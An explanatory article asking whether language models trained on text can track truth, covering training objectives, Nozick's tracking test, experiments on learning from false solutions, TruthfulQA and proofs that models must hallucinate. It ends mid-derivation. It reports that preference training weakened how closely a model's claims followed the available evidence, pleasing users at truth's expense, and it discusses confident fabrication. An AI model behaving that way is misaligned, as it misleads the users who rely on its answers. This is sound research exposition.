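# Can language models trained to produce plausible text track truth, and do Gödel's and Turing's limits bear on it?

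## What would it mean for a language model to track truth?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities one piece at a time. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts. Many critics think this is a mistake in principle. They argue that training fits the models to produce text that sounds right, so their answers are true only by luck. Some add that theorems Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s imply that no program can reliably reach the truth. Whether either claim holds depends on what training rewards and on what "tracking the truth" could mean for a program.

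### How developers build a model

The program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and turns each token into a string of numbers. A neural network, made of many simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable weights, combines these numbers layer by layer. It outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next, given all the tokens so far. For example, after "The cat sat on the", it gives some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark" (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). To write, the program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

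The network's weights are useless before pretraining. Developers feed the network existing text, often trillions of words from websites, books and computer code, and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

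Developers then train it further on sample conversations. Next, in preference training, human or automated judges compare answers, and the training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. The most advanced models also go through reinforcement learning on graded tasks. The model produces intermediate steps and an answer, a checker such as a set of code tests or a program that verifies mathematical proofs scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) criticizes the common practice of grouping this stage with preference training as "post-training". Preference training rewards whatever the judges approve of, whereas a checker, to the extent that it is reliable, rewards meeting a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

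Most products also connect the finished model to tools. A search engine can add documents to the text that the model continues, and an interpreter can run code and return the output. A claim about the model alone may therefore be false of the product.

### Coherence, plausibility and truth

Critics and defenders both say that models produce "coherent" text, and they mean at least three things by it. Text can be coherent in all three senses and still be false. Suppose a model writes a biography of a chemist who never existed. The biography is fluent if the prose reads smoothly, and logically consistent if no sentence contradicts another. Its details can also support each other, as when an obituary mentions both a doctorate in 1934 and a first paper from the same laboratory in 1935. Mutual support is the most persuasive of the three, because each detail makes a reader more confident of the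 rest.

Terms such as "consistency" easily shift in meaning. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a measure of "consistency" based on how well a second model can predict one of the first model's answers from the others. A set of answers could be free of contradiction and still score badly, so the measure is closer to mutual support than to logical consistency.

Plausibility is how likely a statement is to appear in a given kind of text, or how likely a judge is to accept it. It differs from coherence because a single sentence can be plausible with no other text to cohere with. Truth here means agreement with the facts. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is true if the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. Philosophers disagree about whether truth has any deeper nature than that, but their disagreement doesn't settle how a program might get the lead content right.

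### Change the fact and see whether the answer changes

Being right is not enough for tracking. A stopped clock is right at noon, and it would also show twelve if the time were one. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, built a theory of knowledge on this thought in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his account a person who knows something has a true belief that also meets two conditions:

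- If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the claim were true, even in slightly different circumstances, the person would believe it.

The stopped clock fails the first condition. A smoke alarm that never sounds without a fire but misses half of all fires meets the first condition but fails the second.

As a definition of knowledge, these conditions have a well-known defect, which is that they allow somebody to know "p and q" without knowing q. Wolff (1998), in *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)*, reports that many philosophers regard this as a reductio of the whole approach, although Nozick had pointed it out himself. The defect matters little if the conditions are used only as a test. For a language model, the test also needs no theory of belief, because "answers" can replace "believes". The test is to change the fact, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer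 changes.

Experimenters can do this when the fact is in the text given to the model. In one experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the information available to the model was positive, negative or missing, and the researchers measured how closely the model's claims followed it. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). It fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after preference training, which rewarded the model for satisfying users.

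Facts in the outside world are harder to change. We can't move Australia's capital and retrain a model to see how its answer changes, so we have to ask what causes the answer. If Australia had chosen Melbourne, millions of documents would now name Melbourne as the capital, and a model trained on them would very probably give that answer, so the model tracks this fact. By contrast, people repeat that red enrages bulls whatever the truth about bulls' eyesight, and a model that has merely picked up the belief from them fails Nozick's first condition. A model can therefore track some facts and miss others, so whether it tracks truth has no single answer for the whole system.

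Tracking also differs from calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. But in a city where it rains three days in ten, a weather forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning, whether or not a storm was coming. Listeners can use calibration to judge how far to rely on a stated confidence, but it does not show that the forecasts respond to the weather.

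Truthfulness, honesty and truth-seeking also differ. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if what it states matches what it believes. A system that mistakes a plane for a bird and reports a bird is therefore honest but not truthful. Truth-seeking is the ability to reason past a belief instilled by training. An imaginary chatbot trained on church texts in 1543 would need this ability to evaluate Copernicus's claims fairly.

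### Two routes from a fact to an answer

A model's answers can depend on facts only if the facts reach them somehow, and Reynolds distinguishes an inherited route from a live one. In the inherited route, people observed or measured something and wrote down the result, others corrected it, and the model learned from the text in training. In the live route, a search result, an instrument reading or the output of a program enters the text that the model continues while it is answering. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, for any patterned support that helps a system get things right.

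A model can inherit truth-tracking from its training text only where the writers corrected that text against the facts. Propaganda leaves statistical traces as durable as those of a scientific literature, but propagandists adjusted their text to suit their audience and the party line, and a model trained on it inherits those adjustments. The inheritance also stops when training ends, so a model without tools cannot track this morning's exchange rate, however much economics it has learned. Training against a checker does not remove this limit, because skill at arithmetic does not let a model tell whether today's sales figure is right.

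Reynolds illustrates the live route with the lead sample. A calibrated instrument with a log of its checks can produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", and so can a model working from text alone, because numbers like that are common in laboratory reports. The two sentences mean the same thing and both may be true, but only the instrument's would have been different if the sample had contained 5 mg.

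A model with a search tool can still appear to consult a source without the relevant fact influencing its answer. The search index may be out of date, or it may return only part of a record, or a passage that resembles the question in wording but is unrelated to it. Running code often works better, because a failed test can reveal that the model's function is wrong and lead the model to fix it.

Reynolds therefore predicts that models without tools should do well where text on a subject is plentiful, stable and repetitive, and badly on recent events, obscure sources, exact quantities and verbatim details such as quotations and lists of authors. Search should help with questions that existing records can answer, and much less with questions that need a new measurement. Reynolds proposes experiments to test these predictions but reports no results on real systems, so the predictions are best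 read as a reasoned guess about where models will fail to track truth.

### The argument from the training objective

There are two independent arguments that language models cannot track truth, one about what training rewards and the other about what any program can do.

The strongest form of the argument from training holds that models are trained for plausibility, not truth. Pretraining changes a model's weights only to make the observed text more probable, and preference training changes them only to make approved answers more probable. Neither calculation includes whether the text is true, so training reinforces a false sentence that people often write, or that judges like, as much as it would a true one. On this view, a model's answer is true only when the truth happens to be plausible, and when the two differ the model will follow plausibility. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz,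 2026) argues that a true statement need not be probable, since unlikely things happen every day, such as somebody winning the lottery. It adds that a lie repeated a million times in the training text becomes probable but is still false.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. Their thought experiment, the best-known version of this argument, imagines two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. But when a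 bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know which things the words stand for.

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, which leaves out much of what developers now do after pretraining. Their conclusion is about meaning, but their octopus example also applies to truth. The octopus has access only to the messages on the cable, so a fact that never affects the messages can never affect its replies. Many facts do affect the messages, however. If the coconuts on A's island ran out, A would mention it, and the octopus's later replies could change accordingly. On Nozick's test, the octopus might track many facts about islands it has never seen.

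Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) make a different charge, arguing that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, a bullshitter ignores it. Their reason is that ChatGPT's designers built it to produce convincing text. They grant that true sentences may be likelier continuations than false ones, and that the program may therefore do better than chance, but good human bullshit also contains some truth.

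Even if the critics are right that language models are indifferent to truth, that does not settle whether the models track it. A thermometer tracks the temperature without caring about it. Reynolds therefore recasts the complaint, arguing that a text-only system lacks a route by which the relevant facts can reach it and that the remedy is to supply one. An advantage of this version is that researchers can test it by adding a search engine or an instrument and recording which errors go away.

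In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, Romain Brette argues that if the training text contains both "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat", a statistical model of it will give one answer or the other depending on how the question is worded. Restricting the text to good textbooks would not help, Brette argues, because science is a debate in which rival theories coexist. A larger model would not help either. When its sources confidently contradict each other, it would confidently contradict itself, where a sensible reader would have doubts. This is a fair description of a program that only imitates its sources. But people also learn from libraries full of contradictions, and some of them come to well-founded views, so Brette's argument also needs the premise that training on text cannot produce anything that weighs one source against another.

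The main philosophical reply addresses that premise. Pretraining minimises errors in predicting tokens, but Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from this that predicting tokens is all a model does. The inference ignores the later stages of training, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection, for example, favours only traits that lead to surviving offspring, yet it produced eyes. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but they argue that a model may still come to represent the world as a means to better predictions.

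Their leading example is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could read off from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, although the lists never showed a board. Reynolds points out that the example is limited because the moves in Othello completely determine the position, while ordinary text rarely determines the facts it is about. So the reply shows that we can't infer from a model's training objective that it is unable to track truth. It does not show that any given model tracks any given fact, which researchers have to find out by studying trained models.

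### The argument from the limits of proof and computation

The other argument would stand even if training rewarded truth perfectly. A language model is a program, and so is a model with a search engine and a calculator attached. Gödel proved that no formal system of a certain broad kind can prove every truth of arithmetic, and Turing proved that for some classes of yes-or-no questions, no single program answers every question correctly. For any given model, there are therefore questions it cannot answer correctly, and a model that gives a definite answer to every question will get some wrong. Evidence that models represent the world does not refute this argument, because whatever computes the representation is subject to the same limits. The argument's importance depends on whether people actually ask the questions that a model cannot answer correctly, and on whether the model has to give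 a definite answer when it could say "I don't know".

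## Does predicting text reward truth or only plausibility?

The argument from training starts with the claim that pretraining rewards a model only for matching its training text. That claim is correct, but its implications for a trained model's answers are much less clear, because what people write depends partly on the facts.

### What the loss measures

For each token in the pretraining text, the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Over a whole text it adds up to the cross-entropy loss:

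L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and q is the probability the model gave it after seeing the earlier tokens.

To find the model with the lowest loss, take one context and let p(y) be the fraction of the time that continuation y follows it in the training text. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

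The part that contains only p is the entropy of the text, which doesn't depend on the model. The part that contains q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies in the text exactly. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses the same identity to explain why a pretrained model's probabilities reflect how often things occur in its training data.

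Suppose that 70% of the documents that discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis say, rightly, that it doesn't, and 30% repeat the myth that it does. If the model gives the right answer probability q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that gave the right answer 99% would have a loss of 1.39, more than twice as high, although anyone who wanted correct answers would prefer it. If 70% of the documents had repeated the myth, the best predictor would have given the myth 70%, because the formula includes how common each answer is in the documents but not which answer is true.

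Rewarding a model for matching text can differ from rewarding it for being right, even when all the text is correct. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) considers mathematics and coding problems that have several correct solutions. A checker would accept any of them, but cross-entropy also penalises a model for producing them in different proportions from those in its training examples.

### How the facts get into the text

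The loss still depends partly on the truth. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, point out that next-token prediction combines everything that influences how a person continues a sentence into a single score, including world knowledge and truth as well as mood, tone and personality. For example, people who measure the boiling point of ethanol write down roughly the same number because they are measuring the same thing, while people who misremember it write down a variety of numbers. A predictor that learns how often each number appears will then assign a higher probability to the right number than to any particular wrong one.

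Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with a network of fictional facts and simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about them. Each expert had some facts wrong, independently of the others. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, a small model trained on their writing completed over 80% of the facts correctly. This happened because, on a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common.

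The model reached this accuracy only when it always gave its most likely answer. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 1 the model was about as inaccurate as the experts. Its probabilities still matched the text, as the loss requires, and the improvement came from picking the most probable answer, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier used low temperature to get a model trained on records of chess games to play, in some cases, better than every player in the records.

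A vote can give the wrong answer when many people make the same mistake. If 30 of the 100 experts shared one misconception and only 20 knew the right answer, a model at temperature 0 would produce the misconception every time. Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions. They suggest that the correct answer can still be the most common if people write mostly about what they know, because lawyers then write more of the text about law than everyone else does. In their simulations, a model could do well even when each expert knew only a small part of the facts, but it needed many experts who kept closely to their own subjects.

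### A test with right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

In these experiments the right answer was more common than any one error. It is harder to say whether training favours truth when truth has no such advantage. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one.

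Krestnikov compared two kinds of error. In the "random" condition a step went wrong unpredictably, so that 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the "coherent" condition every problem of a given type contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. After training, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average in the random condition, and measured what share of the total probability the correct solution held:

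share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each false solution)]

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would minimize the loss and score 50%. Anything above 50% must therefore come from how the network learns, not from what the loss rewards.

The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions when the alternatives contained random errors, and 59.4% on a second, differently built set of problems. When the alternatives followed the coherent false rule, the four models assigned between 43.5% and 48.8% to correct solutions. These shares don't show that the models preferred the false rule, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

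The three smaller models scored below 50% even against random errors, and the smallest, with 3.5 million parameters, scored only 18.6%. Krestnikov attributes part of this shortfall to the measure, because small models assign some probability to solutions that never occurred in training. Even when trained on similar arithmetic without errors, a model of the smallest size assigned only 64.1% probability to the correct answers. On the second set of problems, the advantage for correct solutions appeared in models with as few as 12 million parameters. The excess of about nine points is therefore well established at 86 million parameters but uncertain below that.

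Other researchers usually measure such preferences in pairs, by checking whether the model gives the correct solution more probability than one incorrect solution, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model gives the correct solution 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten errors. It has no preference for truth, yet the correct solution ranks higher in every comparison because each error gets only 5%. In the same 86-million-parameter models that gave the correct solutions a 59.0% share, the correct solution ranked higher in 87.4% of pairwise comparisons.

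The same problem undid Krestnikov's original explanation. The idea was that training favours whatever is cheapest to store. One correct rule covers many problems, whereas random errors have to be memorised one at a time. Krestnikov built two experiments to show this and has since withdrawn both as evidence of a compression mechanism:

- One experiment increased the number of false rules in the training text. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the correct solutions' share of the probability stayed at about 48%.
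- The other made a single false rule more complicated by having it store between 1 and 64 constants. The correct solution did better and better against the one false solution in the text, rising from 55.6% to 71.8% at 86 million parameters. Against all the solutions the rule could have produced, its share went from 55.6% to 51.3%.

In both cases the models had not learned which false solution to expect, so they spread their probability over several. The correct solution was compared with only one of these, and that gave it its advantage. The second experiment has an exception. Its simplest false rule was consistent, yet the correct solutions still scored 55.6% against it. That rule altered only the first multiplication in each problem, and Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurement for why it behaved differently.

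Krestnikov also trained models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems. The correct solutions' share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against one coherent rule, so a much larger model did not show a stronger preference for truth. In a third condition, the size of the error depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn, and the correct solutions' share fell to 43.1% to 44.7%. This too is weaker evidence of a preference for falsehood than it looks, because the correct solution still had a 64% to 72% share against only the false solution that fit the pattern, and the lower overall share could mean that the models predicted the arithmetic less confidently.

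Some results bear more directly on what a user would see. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions to 500 new problems, always choosing the most likely token. Models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of them, and those trained on a coherent false rule solved 35.5%. When the false rule was also more common than the correct one, the model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. These pairwise figures are sound because a single rule gives only one false solution per problem.

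The pattern seems to hold for ordinary prose. Krestnikov took paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of real and altered paragraphs preferred the real ones in only 46% to 49% of pairs. All these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. But the results suggest that learning from text modestly filters out scattered mistakes but does little to filter out systematic falsehoods. Astrology, for example, has fixed rules about dates and signs, which a model can learn as easily as the rules of a calendar.

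### Guessing whether a document is reliable

Krestnikov's problems gave the model no clue about whether a right or a wrong solution would follow, but real documents usually contain such clues. An astrology column looks different from an astronomy textbook, and the best predictor assigns different probabilities in each, because the loss compares the model's predictions with the text that follows in that context. A model can therefore lower its loss by inferring what kind of document it is predicting.

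Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues turned this idea into a small mathematical model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). They assume that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. Each of their documents contains two statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Churchill's nationality was British". In a fraction ρ of the documents, both statements are correct. In the rest, both answers are drawn at random from a list of |A| possibilities.

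A predictor that has memorised all the facts but ignores the first statement should give the correct answer in the second statement a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

With 80% truthful documents and 100 possible answers, this is 0.8 + 0.2/100 = 0.802. The extra 0.002 comes from random answers that happen to be right.

The predictor can do better by using the first statement. Truthful documents, which always begin with a correct statement, account for 0.8 of all cases. Unreliable documents that begin with a correct statement by luck account for 0.2 × 1/100 = 0.002. So after one correct statement, the probability that the document is truthful is 0.8/0.802, or about 0.9975, and the probability of a correct second answer rises from 0.802 to about 0.998. The predictor gains this without any labels of true or false, because one statement helps it predict the next. As the list of possible answers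 grows, the reduction in loss approaches 0.72 bits per prediction when 80% of documents are truthful, and a maximum of one bit when half are.

The same calculation lowers the probability of the correct answer when the first statement is false. In this model, truthful documents never contain errors, so a false first statement shows that the document is unreliable and that its second answer will be random. The best predictor has the correct answer in memory, but it minimizes its expected loss by lowering that answer's probability from 0.802 to 0.01.

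When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small networks on such documents, the networks learned in two phases. They memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches and for a while gave the correct answer even in false documents. After about 7,500 batches they began to distinguish true documents from false ones, and their confidence in the correct answer dropped in the false ones.

In the simplest version, the researchers could see how this works. After the first statement, the network adds the answer it has memorised for that subject and subtracts the answer the text gave. The two cancel if they agree, and both remain if they differ. A later step scales the result to a fixed length. After a true statement, little remains besides the network's memorised answer for the second subject, so the scaling magnifies that answer and makes the prediction confident. After a false statement, the uncancelled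 answers take up part of the fixed length, so the prediction is much less confident. The scaled states that follow true and false statements also lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, which is the "linear truth encoding" of the title. In fully trained networks, the encoding appeared even when 99.9% of the documents were truthful, but not when all of them were, presumably because detecting falsehoods doesn't improve predictions when the training text contains none.

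Their evidence that real text has the required structure is weak. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of the mentioned events as certainly false, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But this kind of label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so a correct report that a rumoured attack never took place would count. The result may therefore show that denials, rather than errors, tend to appear together.

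Their test on an existing model is more convincing. They gave Llama-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability it assigned to the correct answer in the next one was 4.55 times lower than after true ones. A question that contains a mistaken claim may therefore make a false answer more likely, at least if the model has only been pretrained.

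For this small model, "true" means whatever answer the training text usually gives for a subject. If most documents gave the same wrong capital for a country, the network would treat the few correct documents as unreliable. Inferring reliability helps a predictor recognise sources that depart from the consensus of its training text, but something else has to produce that consensus.

### TruthfulQA and the persona hypothesis

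Research on these questions began with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark, or standard test, of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Its results are now mostly of historical interest. It was designed to isolate "imitative falsehoods", false answers that have high probability in the training text. Giving such an answer is a sign that a model has learned the text successfully, so more training of the same kind should make the problem worse, whereas it should help a model that gets 1,241 × 123 wrong because it hasn't learned the text well enough.

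The results fitted this prediction. The best model, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. A small GPT-3 model, asked what happens if you smash a mirror, answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on trivia questions that were worded like those in the benchmark but didn't involve a misconception, which suggests that the wording did not cause their worse results on the benchmark.

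However, Lin and colleagues had tested many candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that other GPT-3 models did significantly better on the questions not filtered this way. The 58% score is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-3 repeated myths in ordinary use.

The benchmark also left unexplained why small changes in prompting or training could make models much more truthful if they simply repeat what is common. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models group the sources in their training text into "personas", clusters of writers who resemble each other. Encyclopedias, newspapers and health agencies share a formal style and agree on many facts, so a model can learn to treat them as one kind of writer and carry that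 writer's reliability over to new subjects. Ravfogel's group later showed that style is not essential to this, using artificial documents that had none.

Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early chatbot model, on questions from TruthfulQA. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity while it processed a question could predict somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. When they trained Alpaca further on correct answers to some of the questions, its truthfulness on the remaining, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain.

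A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned from the examples to contradict the question. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on correct answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though training on false answers clearly lowered it, to 31%.

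Their experiment with invented arithmetic is better evidence because they controlled the training text. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and several artificial writers used one or the other. When some writers were reliable on all operators and others on none, a small network could apply the true meaning for a reliable writer, even on operators it had not seen that writer use. When each writer was reliable on a different set of operators, the network behaved erratically. So a predictor can learn something like a reliable type of writer if reliable writers have enough in common.

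In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims from invented sources. The models favored claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version turned out to be a flawed test, because it offered several false answers that paraphrased one another. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could exploit such patterns to score 79.6% without seeing the questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) replaced this format with a choice between one true and one false answer, though it found little sign that models had been exploiting the old one.

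The replacement has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. It picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They report that another group trained a small language model to reach 83% from the answers alone. Namjoo and colleagues have released a reduced set of 476 questions on which the six features are almost useless. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

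The finding that larger models are less truthful has not lasted either. Evans and colleagues report that by January 2025 the best chatbot was probably close to human performance on the new version of TruthfulQA, and that the most capable models tended to score highest. They attribute much of this to training after pretraining, since base models score well below chatbots of similar general ability. But they also report that recent base models seem to improve on TruthfulQA as they grow. Models that predict text better therefore no longer seem to repeat more myths, at least on these questions. One possible reason is that larger models are better at recognising when a question calls for a careful writer's answer. Another is that their training text now contains many discussions of the myths and of the benchmark itself.

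## Why do models trained on true text still state falsehoods?

TruthfulQA and Krestnikov's experiments concern falsehoods already in the training text. Even if a developer removed all of them, a model trained on the remaining text would still write false statements, including some that nobody had written before. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text well must do this, at a rate one can estimate by counting facts in its training data.

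One example is a post in which somebody reports having a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. Such posts are common, so a good predictor assigns them a fair amount of probability. A program that writes by sampling from those probabilities will combine a person, a dish, a café and a day into a realistic post. Almost every such combination is false, and the program has no way to work out who ate what.

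Kalai and Vempala call facts like these arbitrary, because nobody can infer them from other facts. Systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn from other examples. Their argument gives no reason to expect errors about systematic facts.

### Using a model to classify statements

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed more generally that writing true statements is, roughly, at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.

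They take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into V, the valid ones, and E, the false ones. "I don't know" counts as valid, and the training text contains only valid statements. They then test the model as a classifier. Half of the test consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the kind of text the model learns from. The other half consists of false statements picked evenly from E. The model doesn't have to label anything. The tester looks up the probability that the model gives each statement and takes it as a verdict of "valid" if it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. For any language model,

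err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood in it, so a biography with one wrong date counts as an error just like a biography with ten.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model, used as a classifier, gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
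- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small on subjects where there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Let T be the set of statements above the threshold, q(T) the total probability the model gives them, and p(T) the share of the text that they make up. Then δ is the difference between q(T) and p(T), ignoring its sign.

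The factor of two arises because false statements make up half of the test. Each false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the classification errors.

The other kind of classification error is a valid statement below the threshold. These statements' share of the text is twice their share of the test. The model's total probability for everything below the threshold differs from their share of the text by at most δ. Very little of this probability can go to valid statements, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to false statements, and adding the two cases gives the inequality.

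### Facts that the text mentions only once

The inequality is useful only if we know how large the classification error is, which we can work out for birthdays. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model has no information about it, so the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose that k of the 365 possible dates pass the threshold. The classifier then has a 1 − k/365 chance of rejecting the right date, and it accepts k/365 of the wrong dates on average. These add up to one for any k, so the classifier's error rate on this person is one half, the same as random guessing. Doubling this gives one. The model's rate of false birthdays is therefore at least roughly the share of birthday statements about people whose birthdays are missing from its training text.

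Nobody can directly count what is missing from a sample, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. (This is unrelated to Turing's theorem about programs.) The estimated chance that the next item will be new is the fraction of items in the sample that appeared exactly once. If you remove an item at random, it will be absent from the rest of the sample only if it appeared once. So this fraction is how often an item would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

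Kalai and Vempala call this fraction the monofact rate. The later paper calls it the singleton rate, sr, and counts the questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. The model should therefore give false birthdays at least 18% of the time, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.9 and the formula would give no useful minimum, so the result is informative only for large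 bodies of text.

National capitals are also hard to infer from other facts, but the training text mentions nearly all of them many times. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so the formula gives no minimum, and models in fact rarely get capitals wrong.

The 20% is a share of statements about birthdays as they come up in text, where Einstein's counts many times and a stranger's once, not a share of all people. The errors also need not be about the singletons. The proof includes a model that memorizes every birthday in its training text, including those it saw once, and makes errors only about people absent from that text. That model's error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum from the same assumptions.

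Collecting more text may not help much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a few items are very common and most are rare, and that the fraction appearing only once in these collections often stays about the same as they grow. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the related argument that the number of examples a model needs to learn arbitrary facts grows in proportion to the number of facts. It concludes that no feasible body of text could eliminate hallucination on open-ended questions about such facts, but this would follow only if the model had to answer rather than decline.

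### Why pretraining makes δ small

A model could satisfy the inequality without stating any falsehoods if δ were large enough, but pretraining tends to reduce δ. Suppose the statements above the threshold get 70% of the model's probability but make up only 60% of the text. Lowering all their probabilities by the same small factor, and raising the others to compensate, would reduce the cross-entropy loss.

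To show this in general, multiply the probability of every statement in T by 1 + α and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If L was the loss before the change, the new loss is

L + log(1 + α q(T)) − p(T) log(1 + α)

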